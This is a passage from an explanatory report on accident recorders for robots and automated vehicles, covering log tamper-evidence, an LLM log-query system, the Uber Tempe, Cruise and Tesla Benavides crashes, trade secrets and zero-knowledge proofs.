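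Similarly, the signature shows only that the sender held the private key. A manufacturer that holds the key could compose a false recording, hash it and sign it. The block numbers show roughly when each hash reached the blockchain, so they would help to expose a forgery made a week after the accident, but not software that had written false entries from the start. Signed commands between agents, as in Audita, address only the question of who sent an instruction.

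Tamper-evidence is still useful because it limits the time in which someone can forge a record. A manufacturer that learns of an accident on Monday can't change Sunday's protected entries without detection. To check whether those entries were correct, an investigator has to compare them with other evidence, such as camera images, marks at the scene or another robot's log.

### A language model reads the log

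The León system also answers questions about its recordings. A program reduces the Rosbag to short, time-stamped lines of text about the robot's position, speed, goals, route and behaviour tree. It then divides the text into pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts the question the same way, finds the most similar pieces and gives them to a language model, Llama 2 7B, which writes the answer.

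Developers don't have to write log entries to explain the robot's behaviour, because the software infers some reasons afterwards. If the distance between neighbouring points on the planned route grows, the software treats this as a change of route and uses the laser data to look for an obstacle. The inference is sensible, but an investigator should not mistake it for a reason the robot logged when it turned.

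The team asked 16 questions six times about each of three simulated runs, which gave 288 answers. In the first run, the robot reached three goals without meeting an obstacle. In the second, an obstacle forced it to take another route. The third run added a second obstacle that blocked the only door to the robot's first goal, so it had to abandon that goal. GPT-4 then compared each answer with a reference answer.

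At least 75 percent of the answers were correct in every run. The system did well on questions about changes of route, which are among the most useful to an investigator. It did worse on some simple facts. In all three runs it had trouble giving the robot's starting position, often confusing it with a later one. In the first run it answered only a little over half the questions about goals and locations correctly, and in the third it sometimes failed to recognise that the robot had abandoned a goal. The reference answers came from the same log, so these are errors in retrieving or reading the evidence, which hashing would not prevent.

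Seventeen people also rated 48 of the explanations on five qualities, including clarity, completeness and usefulness. Most ratings were high. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.979, a measure of how consistently the five ratings rise and fall together. Like the CORTEX ratings, the alpha doesn't measure whether the explanations are accurate. The researchers found that opinions on some inaccurate explanations varied widely, and suspect that people find it hard to judge how useful such explanations are.

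As with CORTEX, an investigator should check each answer against the log lines behind it.

### What the programs don't publish

The León recorder captures part of the robot's working memory. The topics it records include the robot's estimated position, its planned route, and costmaps, which show where the software estimates that driving is risky. The recorder can capture this data because the navigation software is split into several programs that have to share it. If one large program did the same work, it could keep all of this data internal, out of the recorder's reach.

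In the invented crash, a recorder could copy the merged distance of 2.1 m if one program combined the laser and camera readings and sent the result to another that applied the stopping rule. If a single program did both jobs, the recorder would get only the two raw readings and the wheel command, because the merged distance, which explains the crash, would never leave the program. Both robots would drive identically, and an outsider could not tell from the missing entry whether the software had computed a merged distance at all.

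Some behaviour has no visible cause in the log. Another paper from the León group, Rodríguez-Lera, González-Santamarta and colleagues, in *Towards explainability in robotics* (2022), treats an investigation as two searches. One function, β, takes a behaviour b and returns the events that triggered it. Another, α, takes an event e and returns the facts from the robot's software that caused it. They call the result a "perfect mapping" if it includes every cause. In practice it is usually incomplete:

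logged causes of e ⊂ all causes of e

The sign ⊂ means that the log contains only some of the causes. One example is a robot that stalls after a certain time. A timer can run out inside a program without sending a message, so the log may show that the robot stopped but not what led to it. Online services create another gap, because a robot that sends a picture to an outside recognition service gets back a label with very little information about how the service chose it.

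Even a published value may differ from the one another program used. The recorder copies what the sender published, while the deciding program works from the last message it received. If that program missed an update, it may have acted on an old distance while the log contains the new one. The León tests show that a busy recorder can lose messages, and a busy navigation program might lose them too. The shared graph in CORTEX reduces this discrepancy.

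ROS programs can also communicate through services, in which one program sends a request and another replies. The León recording contains only topics, so it would not include a reply such as "path clear" unless some program also published it on a topic.

An add-on recorder can therefore be only partly independent of the manufacturer, which would have to publish selected internal values, such as merged distances, the limits in the robot's rules and the options it rejected. The manufacturer wouldn't have to reveal any code, and for a ROS robot the change might mean adding a few topics. ROPOD's configuration file already has a place to list them.

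## Raw and merged sensor values in the Tempe crash

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90, was running experimental driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car stored both raw and merged sensor values, and investigators used both.

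The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. It attributes several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also lists what the software registered and predicted, at intervals of a fraction of a second.

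### What the car recorded

The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in every direction. The software combined their data to detect objects and put each one in a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go. This table condenses the NTSB timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
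|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
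| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Unchanged |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths the software predicted for the object touched the car's path. The software then planned to steer around the object on the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It suppressed braking for one second, sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

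The car was already slowing before the emergency, and the log contains a plan, made 3.6 seconds before impact, to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. An investigator who read only the speed column could easily mistake this slowing for a reaction to the pedestrian.

### Why the prediction kept starting again

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a goal set by its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally got the goal of following that lane. When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. An object classed as "other" also had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still.

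A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. Herzberg was about 3 metres from the edge of the median when the radar first detected her. Going by the lane widths, the middle of the car's lane was about 12 metres from that edge. Covering the 9 metres between them in 5.6 seconds means walking at about 1.6 metres per second. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting her for a full second. Extending her movement in a straight line gives:

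1.6 m/s × 4.2 s = 6.7 m

That would have put her in the car's lane just as the car arrived. But at that moment the software changed her class from "other" to "vehicle" and predicted that she would stay where she was.

The software also predicted her path wrongly when her classification had stayed the same long enough for it to use some of her earlier positions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It could not assign her the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

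The earliest published figures came from the NTSB's preliminary findings. KJZZ (2018), an Arizona radio station, reported that the car detected Herzberg 6 seconds before impact and registered a need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. (The final report revised these to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds.) Raj Rajkumar, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, inferred from these figures that the software had apparently predicted the collision too late, but finding out why required the full series of classes and paths.

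### With only the raw values

If the car had stored only its sensor readings, the radar and lidar data would show an object more than 5 seconds before impact, and successive lidar scans would show it crossing the road.

The camera pictures would be less help. In the recordings from both forward-facing cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much better than the video suggests. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer drove the same car slowly towards the spot and could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away. An investigator who relied on the recordings might wrongly conclude that Herzberg had stepped out of the dark too late for anyone to react.

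The raw data alone would prove that Herzberg was visible, but not why the car failed to brake. The software might have discarded the lidar readings as noise, it might have ordered the car to brake and the brakes failed, or it might have registered her and predicted that she would stay out of the way. The logged classes and paths show that the third explanation is right.

### With only the merged values

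With only the classes and predicted paths, an investigator could follow the software's steps but not judge whether each classification was reasonable. At 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 metres from the point of collision, the software classed a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. This mistake would be understandable if the lidar had returned only a few scattered points, but if it had returned a clear outline of a person, the classifier was poor. The log entry would be "vehicle" in both cases. Confidence values would have helped a little, but the NTSB timeline doesn't give any.

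Uber provided the best evidence on this question by running the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a background document for the investigation, Uber reported that the newer version recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. The car would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. If Uber's results are correct, the sensors had captured enough to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the old classifier was at fault.

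The replay is limited as evidence, partly because Uber ran it and reported the result itself. The newer software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, but it also included many other changes, so the test doesn't show which of them would have been enough. Running the old software with only that rule changed would have been more informative. The recorded data also stop matching the scene once the replayed car brakes, because the real car kept going, so everything after that point has to be simulated.

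Volvo's emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving, so there was no record of what it would have done. Volvo had to rely entirely on simulation, and ran 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

### What Uber had to explain

The investigators depended on Uber for much of the evidence. Uber gave them a summary of the relevant data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor readings and the car's movements. The NTSB group that studied the automation consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and a technical adviser from Volvo.

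The log shows what the software did at each moment, but Uber had to supply the rules behind it:

| What went wrong | Evidence in the log | Explanation from Uber |
|---|---|---|
| The software lost track of Herzberg's direction | The path returned to "static" after most changes of class | A change of class cuts off the object's earlier positions |
| It expected her to move along the road | Predicted paths followed the left lane | Objects in a lane may get the goal of following it, and crossing away from a crosswalk was not a possible goal |
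| It did not brake hard | One second passed between the emergency and the planned slowdown | A rule suppressed braking for one second, and other rules limited it afterwards |

An outsider might have guessed the first rule from the pattern in the log, but not with certainty. The software predicted a static object when the class changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, but predicted movement along the car's lane when the class changed to "bicycle" again at 1.2 seconds. According to the NTSB timeline, the second bicycle classification received a goal, but the timeline gives no reason why the first did not. According to a note to the table, the predictions depended on many other factors.

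The braking rule would have been much harder to guess. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or required deceleration to change by more than 5 m/s² each second. The one-second suppression gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the suppression began. After that second, the car braked if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Uber said it had introduced the suppression because false alarms might cause needless violent manoeuvres.

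Once investigators know these rules, they can use the log to check them. The suppression ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, which matches the stated length. The log also allows a check on whether the car could have stopped. At 1.2 seconds, it was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and the logged speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. Its stopping distance at the software's maximum deceleration would have been:

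(19.3 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 7 m/s²) = 26.6 m

So the car could not have stopped within Uber's limits. But the Tempe police calculated that it could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it would have needed just under 21 metres to stop if the brakes had reached full force instantly, which real brakes don't do. Even if the car had stopped slightly too late, it would have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed. The log therefore supports Uber's account of how the rule worked, but it also shows how serious the rule's consequences were. Judging whether false alarms were common enough to justify the rule would take records from many other trips.

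These explanations fill a few paragraphs and contain no program code, so a recorder could store them alongside the log without breaking the black-box principle. The principle works less well for the classifier, because neither the log nor Uber's published explanations show why the software classed Herzberg as a vehicle, and there may be no simple rule that explains it.

Volvo's factory-fitted modules had separately stored the car's movements, and the NTSB found that their data agreed with Uber's, but no second recorder had stored the classes or predicted paths. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

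US law bars NTSB accident reports from civil suits for damages, as it does in aviation, so Uber had less reason to withhold information than it would have had in court. In a lawsuit such as the Tesla Autopilot trial, the two sides may even dispute who can read the data.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then dragged her about 6 metres. After California suspended its driverless permits, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. The combined report that Cruise (2024) made public traces the second movement to an error about where the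 woman was:

1. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking by then to avoid her.
2. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. At about 0.25 seconds, it detected that something was occupying the space ahead and began to brake and steer.
3. The car hit her at 18.6 mph. The software detected a collision and used its latest estimate of her position to work out which part of the car had hit her.
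4. That estimate was wrong. Just before impact, the relevant lidars could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software concluded that she was beside the car and registered a side collision.
5. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For this side collision, the software instead chose to pull over and stop in the outermost lane.
6. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled. The software rejected the spot and drove on, reaching 7.7 mph.
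7. The left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. The software registered a fault 5.8 seconds after impact and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest 3 seconds later.

Exponent traced this error by comparing raw and merged values. The left wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The merged position and the decision were consistent with a side collision followed by the response the designers had intended. An investigator with only those values would miss the error, and one with only the images would see a car drive off with a person underneath but couldn't explain why. Together, the records show that the software followed its rule but had the wrong position.

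The investigators again needed to know the software's rules. The car's classification of the woman became intermittent just before impact, but Exponent ruled out a classification problem like the one in Tempe as the cause of the dragging. Cruise's collision software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a pedestrian, so a correct label would not have changed the car's response. The map error also shows that a recorder should store the map, or at least a hash of it, because an investigator who checked only a later, corrected version would miss the mistake.

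Even genuine recordings can mislead people who see only part of them. The first video that Cruise obtained lasted 14 seconds and ended before the car moved off again. That night, staff who did not yet know about the dragging drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop right after the impact. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody at Cruise received a notification until 6:28.

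Exponent had far more access than most outsiders would get. Its engineers spent several days at Cruise, went through the data frame by frame in the company's own viewing software, and questioned its staff repeatedly. They still warned that they could not guarantee that Cruise's material was accurate or complete. Koopman (2024), an academic analysis of the Cruise crash and its aftermath, describes the technical part of the public version as redacted. The missing passages include details of how the software rated the severity of a collision. The public can't check Cruise's side-collision decision the way anyone can redo the Tempe braking calculation from the NTSB's figures.

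## Access to a proprietary record in the Tesla Autopilot trial

Uber and Cruise gave investigators the data from their crashes, but after a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the most important file. The lawyers did not learn that Tesla had a copy on its own servers until a hacker recovered another copy from the wrecked car. The lawsuit, Benavides v. Tesla, shows that the evidence available after a crash can depend on who is able to find and read the log.

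### Two copies of a crash file

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

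After a crash, the car's computer packs its data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. This section calls it the crash file, because it covers the run-up to the crash and not just one moment. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car normally sends the file wirelessly to Tesla, whose system unpacks it, spreads the contents across its servers and indexes them by the Autopilot computer's ID and by trip. Tesla can use this data to make an "augmented video" that shows what the software detected and planned to do.

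Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the file immediately after the crash and that Tesla's servers sent a confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. This usually removes only the computer's link to the file, and the contents remain until newer data overwrite them.

About two months later, David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One ran the central touchscreen and the other ran Autopilot. The two sides later disagreed about which computer held the crash file. A technician copied data from the touchscreen computer and, according to Riso, told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it. Whether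 he switched it on matters because doing so can start a software update, which may overwrite deleted files.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and in May 2023 they asked for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla found a diagnostic log and footage from the forward camera. It searched both indexes for the crash file, found no entry, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

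In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. The hacker advising them, known online as greentheonly, says Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. He objected that this could destroy the evidence, and in October he worked from a forensic copy of its contents instead. Within minutes he found the deleted data and confirmation that Tesla had received the file. He then made his own augmented video.

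### Mistake or concealment

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had known about the file from the start. They accused the company of trying to delete it from its servers, talking the Highway Patrol investigator out of requesting it, and later trying to overwrite the copy in the car. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the car's alleged defect as established.

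Tesla admitted that it had the data all along but called its failure to find it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. It said it had searched diligently, the circumstances were new to it, and it had no reason to try the "unconventional and untested" recovery methods of the plaintiffs' consultant. Its lawyer Joel Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy".

In April 2025 Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of the dispute over the file. She refused harsher penalties, partly because the plaintiffs now had the data and the trial was three months away. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, however, a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to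 delete" the server copy, which fits poorly with an innocent mistake.

Outside investigators have a problem even if Tesla's innocent explanation is right, because a company can then search its own servers in good faith and still miss the main evidence. As a safeguard, when the car uploads a crash file, it could also send the file's hash, which can be as short as 32 bytes, to a regulator or another outside body as a receipt. The hash would reveal nothing about the file's contents, but nobody could later conclude that the file had never existed. In this case, the only known receipt was on a computer in the wrecked car, which the plaintiffs obtained five years after the crash.

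### What the record showed

In the recovered video, the software detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. It plans a path straight through the parked Tahoe. The plaintiffs also had a separate radar log, which they said showed the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) adds several facts that neither side disputed. The car also detected the stop sign and the edge of the road. It gave no audible warning of the obstacles and did not apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact. If the car was travelling at a steady 62 mph, or 27.7 m/s, these events can be put on one timeline:

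| Event | Approximate distance | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver could see the junction | At least 1,000 ft | 11 s |
| Radar detected the Tahoe (plaintiffs' claim) | Over 350 ft | 3.9 s |
| The video shows a vehicle detected | 170 ft | 1.9 s |
| Autopilot shut itself off | 150 ft | 1.65 s |
| The video shows a pedestrian detected | 116 ft | 1.3 s |

Smith told the jury that the data proved McGee had time to react, and the first row supports his claim. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said the car failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The plaintiffs' argument that a warning would have helped looks stronger on the radar data than on the video, because a driver reaching for a phone can do little in the 1.9 seconds the video gives. As in Tempe, the raw and merged values support different conclusions.

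Both sides could also describe the same warnings differently. The car alerted McGee 66 seconds before impact that its cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. According to the court's order, the only later alert before the crash was a visual one when Autopilot shut off. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. Both statements can be true only if the other three warnings came in the first nine seconds of that period.

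The record was weakest on why the software acted as it did. It included no cause for Autopilot's shutdown. The emergency brakes could operate at up to 90 mph, but the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled them. Tesla also said the brakes were designed to respond only to objects in the car's lane. A single logged reason, such as "braking off: accelerator pressed" or "object outside lane", would have shown which rule the software applied, but would also have disclosed part of that rule.

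### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. News reports give the verdict as $243 million, while The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) gives it as $329 million. The larger figure is the total, and the smaller is what Tesla has to pay:

| Damages | Total | Tesla's share |
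|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million | $200 million |
| Sum | $329 million | $242.6 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs separately.

Tesla argued in its motion that McGee alone had caused the crash by speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and that no car available in 2019 could have prevented it. Tesla also complained that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses solely to discuss its handling of the data. Bloom had ruled this issue irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". One of their experts, Mary Cummings, told the press afterwards that she thought the punitive damages were due to a cover-up. If she is right, losing track of the file cost Tesla more than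 anything recorded in it, especially as Smith had told the jury that its contents helped the company.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In September, the plaintiffs asked the appeal court to leave the verdict in place (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to overturn it (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

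### What a log gives away

The dispute over the crash file was about recorded data, not Tesla's source code. The black-box principle lets a manufacturer hand over such data and keep its code secret. It gives much less protection to the rules the code implements, because each logged decision narrows down what those rules could be.

The invented delivery robot stops when its merged distance is below a secret limit, T. If it stops at some distance, T must be greater than that distance. If it drives on, T must be equal to it or smaller. Suppose a competitor gets hold of six log entries with the reasons removed:

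| Merged distance | Decision | What the competitor knows about T |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 m | Drive on | At most 2.10 m |
| 0.60 m | Stop | Over 0.60 m, at most 2.10 m |
| 1.20 m | Drive on | Over 0.60 m, at most 1.20 m |
| 0.90 m | Stop | Over 0.90 m, at most 1.20 m |
| 1.04 m | Drive on | Over 0.90 m, at most 1.04 m |
| 0.97 m | Stop | Over 0.97 m, at most 1.04 m |

If T is a whole number of centimetres, only seven values are left. A continuous log would be more revealing still. A robot that moves at 0.5 metres per second and decides ten times a second logs a distance every 5 cm as it approaches an obstacle, so one ordinary stop narrows T to a range of 5 cm. Ten stops, with the readings falling at random points relative to T, would on average narrow it to:

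2 × 5 cm ÷ (10 + 1) = 0.9 cm

With reasons included, the competitor needs only one entry. "Obstacle_ahead not below 1.0 m" states the limit outright. (A log of the conditions that would have changed a decision, which some designs keep, is just as revealing.)

Storing raw and merged values together gives away the merging formula too. In the invented crash, the laser reads 2.4 m, the camera reads 0.9 m and the merged distance is 2.1 m. If the two weights add up to 1 and the laser's weight is w, then:

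2.4w + 0.9(1 − w) = 2.1, so w = 0.8

Most real rules are harder to infer from logs. A stopping distance may depend on speed, load and the type of obstacle, so a competitor would need entries for many combinations. A neural network has far too many internal values to work out from a few crash records. Logs also reveal common behaviour much faster than rare behaviour. Uber's one-second suppression of braking applied only in emergencies, so months of ordinary driving logs might never have revealed it. An investigator may therefore have only one example of the rule that mattered, even though a competitor can learn a lot from routine logs.

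But some of these secrets are hardly worth protecting, because anyone who buys the delivery robot can measure its stopping distance with a crate and a tape measure. US trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but it generally allows others to work that information out from a product they obtained legally. A manufacturer has a better case for withholding its training data, its source code or a rule that took years of testing to develop.

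### Between secrecy and full disclosure

A manufacturer doesn't have to choose between handing over everything and handing over nothing. The main options in between differ in what they can establish:

| Option | What it can prove | What an investigator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published format and decoder | What the file contains | That the file is complete and the decoder is correct |
| Inspection under a court order | What the company finds and hands over | The company's search, unless outsiders can examine the device |
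| Redacted log | The events left visible | Whoever chose the deletions |
| Replay in a sealed facility | What the software does with given inputs | That it is the same software, and that the inputs are genuine |
| Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs | That a decision followed from a rule fixed earlier | That the robot ran that rule, and that the inputs are genuine |

A decoder is a program that turns a stored file into readable values. After an earlier fatal Tesla crash in California, Fortune (2018) reported that only the company could read the data stored in the car. There was no public decoder in the Benavides case, so access depended on greentheonly's skills. That arrangement is fragile, since he says Tesla has tightened its controls so much that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. The ethical black box draft instead publishes its format. Publishing a format discloses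 almost nothing about the robot's rules, so manufacturers have little reason to refuse. Investigators would still need access to the file itself.

A court can order access, but only once somebody has sued, and the process is slow. The plaintiffs waited about seventeen months from their request to the recovery of the file, and they could not use the company's copy until they had found their own. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that a judge in another Florida case found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded two orders to disclose evidence. Tesla produced 123,000 pages of the requested material four days before the hearing on penalties. Courts can limit who sees trade secrets, so an order need not make them public. New EU rules go further by letting courts presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

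An order is also useless if the data no longer exist. The Legal 500 article advises robot makers to decide before any accident how long to keep sensor data and model outputs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers of AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own, keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. The paper points out that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning. Confidential access lets investigators see such records without publishing them.

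Redaction works best when it removes precision but keeps the events. If the manufacturer rounds every distance in the delivery robot's log to the nearest half metre, the laser reading becomes 2.5 m, the camera reading 1.0 m and the merged distance 2.0 m. The conflict between the sensors is still obvious. A competitor who saw the robot sometimes stop and sometimes drive on at a rounded distance of 1.0 m would know only that T was between about 0.75 m and 1.25 m. But an investigator checking a borderline decision would need to see the original figures in confidence, because the rounded ones wouldn't be precise enough.

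In a sealed facility, the manufacturer installs its software on a computer that neither side can alter alone. The investigator supplies inputs and receives only the resulting decisions. This would improve on the replay in the Tempe case, which Uber ran and reported itself. A hash stored before the accident could confirm that the software was the same version. Replay still reveals the software's rules, and faster than a log does, because the investigator chooses the inputs. If T could be any whole number of centimetres up to 4 metres, the investigator could find it in nine runs by halving the range each time. The facility would need to limit the number of runs or keep the results confidential.

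### Proving that a decision followed the rule

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a computer system to account. The published code may not be the code that made the decision, and even experts may not be able to predict its behaviour by reading it. They write mainly about decisions such as visa applications and tax audits. They propose that an organisation commit to its decision rule in advance and later prove that it applied that rule, without revealing what the rule is.

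The first step is a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The robot's manufacturer joins its limit of 100 cm to a long random number, r, and publishes the hash:

commitment = hash(100 ‖ r)

It can't later claim that the limit was 80 cm, because it would have to find another input with the same hash. Without the random number, a competitor could hash all 400 possible limits in a fraction of a second and see which one matched.

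The second step is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the log shows that the robot drove on at 210 cm. The manufacturer has to prove that 210 − T is not negative, without revealing T. One method works like this:

1. It writes the difference, 110, as nine binary digits: 001101110.
2. It commits to each digit separately, using a type of commitment that allows others to check sums without seeing the numbers.
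3. It proves that every hidden digit is 0 or 1, and that together they make up 210 minus the committed limit.
4. Nine binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 511, so a negative difference would fail the check.

The investigator now knows that driving on was correct under the rule. They also know that T is at most 210 cm, because the log already shows the distance and the decision. The zero-knowledge proof leaks nothing more, but it can't hide this limit on T. The manufacturer could also hide the distance behind a commitment, and an outsider would then learn only that the robot had followed its rule. The robot followed its rule in the invented crash, so the investigator could not find the cause from a valid proof without also seeing the sensor readings.

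The manufacturer could use proofs to answer more useful questions, though. It could prove that its limit was at least 80 cm, as a safety rule might require, or that the robot would have stopped if the merged distance had been 0.9 m. Each answer discloses one fact about the manufacturer's rule, and the investigator decides which facts to ask for.

Proving time is a bigger obstacle when the rule is a neural network. Proving a comparison between two numbers is quick, but a network performs millions or billions of multiplications, and the proof has to cover all of them. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported producing a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues reduced the time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to under 25 seconds.

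If it took 25 seconds to generate a proof of what a robot's vision network computed from one image, and the camera produced 20 images a second, proofs for an hour of driving would take about three weeks to compute. But an investigator rarely needs a full hour. The last five seconds before a crash contain 100 images, and proofs for those would take about 42 minutes. The robot wouldn't have to produce them while driving, as long as it had committed to its software and sensor data before the crash.

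The proof would cover only the committed software. Connecting the proof to the accident requires hardware in the robot that checks which program is running and signs the result, and the investigator has to trust whoever made that hardware.

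## Logged alternatives and replayed commands in TRACE and Audita

To recommend a remedy after an accident, an investigator needs to know what would have made the robot act differently. Two designs from 2026 address this. TRACE logs the actions a robot rejected and the conditions under which it would have chosen them. Audita, which is for groups of robots that take orders from language models, tests a logged command by rerunning the episode without that command. Both designs depend on log entries meaning what they appear to mean, which is much less certain when a neural network controls the robot.

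### What TRACE logs

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, by Cagri Temel, describes TRACE as a layer around a robot's existing software. It writes one record for every decision cycle, with four main parts:

- **Detected objects.** For each object, the record gives its class, position and confidence values. It also lists the sensors that detected the object, how much each contributed, and which region of the sensor data the object came from.
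- **Belief state.** A graph holds the objects and the facts the software inferred from them, such as "aisle blocked", with probabilities and links back to the observations.
- **Chosen action.** The command appears with the alternatives, the rationale and the conditions that would have changed the choice.
- **Deviation.** A number gives the difference between the intended and the actual movement.

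The perception and planning programs have to make this information available, so TRACE depends on the manufacturer just as an add-on recorder does.

In the paper's example, a warehouse robot detects a worker 1.5 m away and stops. Slightly condensed, the record reads:

```
ACTION          stop
RATIONALE       pedestrian at 1.5 m, collision risk 0.70
WOULD SLOW      if distance is 2.0 m or more
WOULD CONTINUE  if collision risk is below 0.2
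EVIDENCE        laser scan > cluster of points > pedestrian
                > distance > risk > action
```

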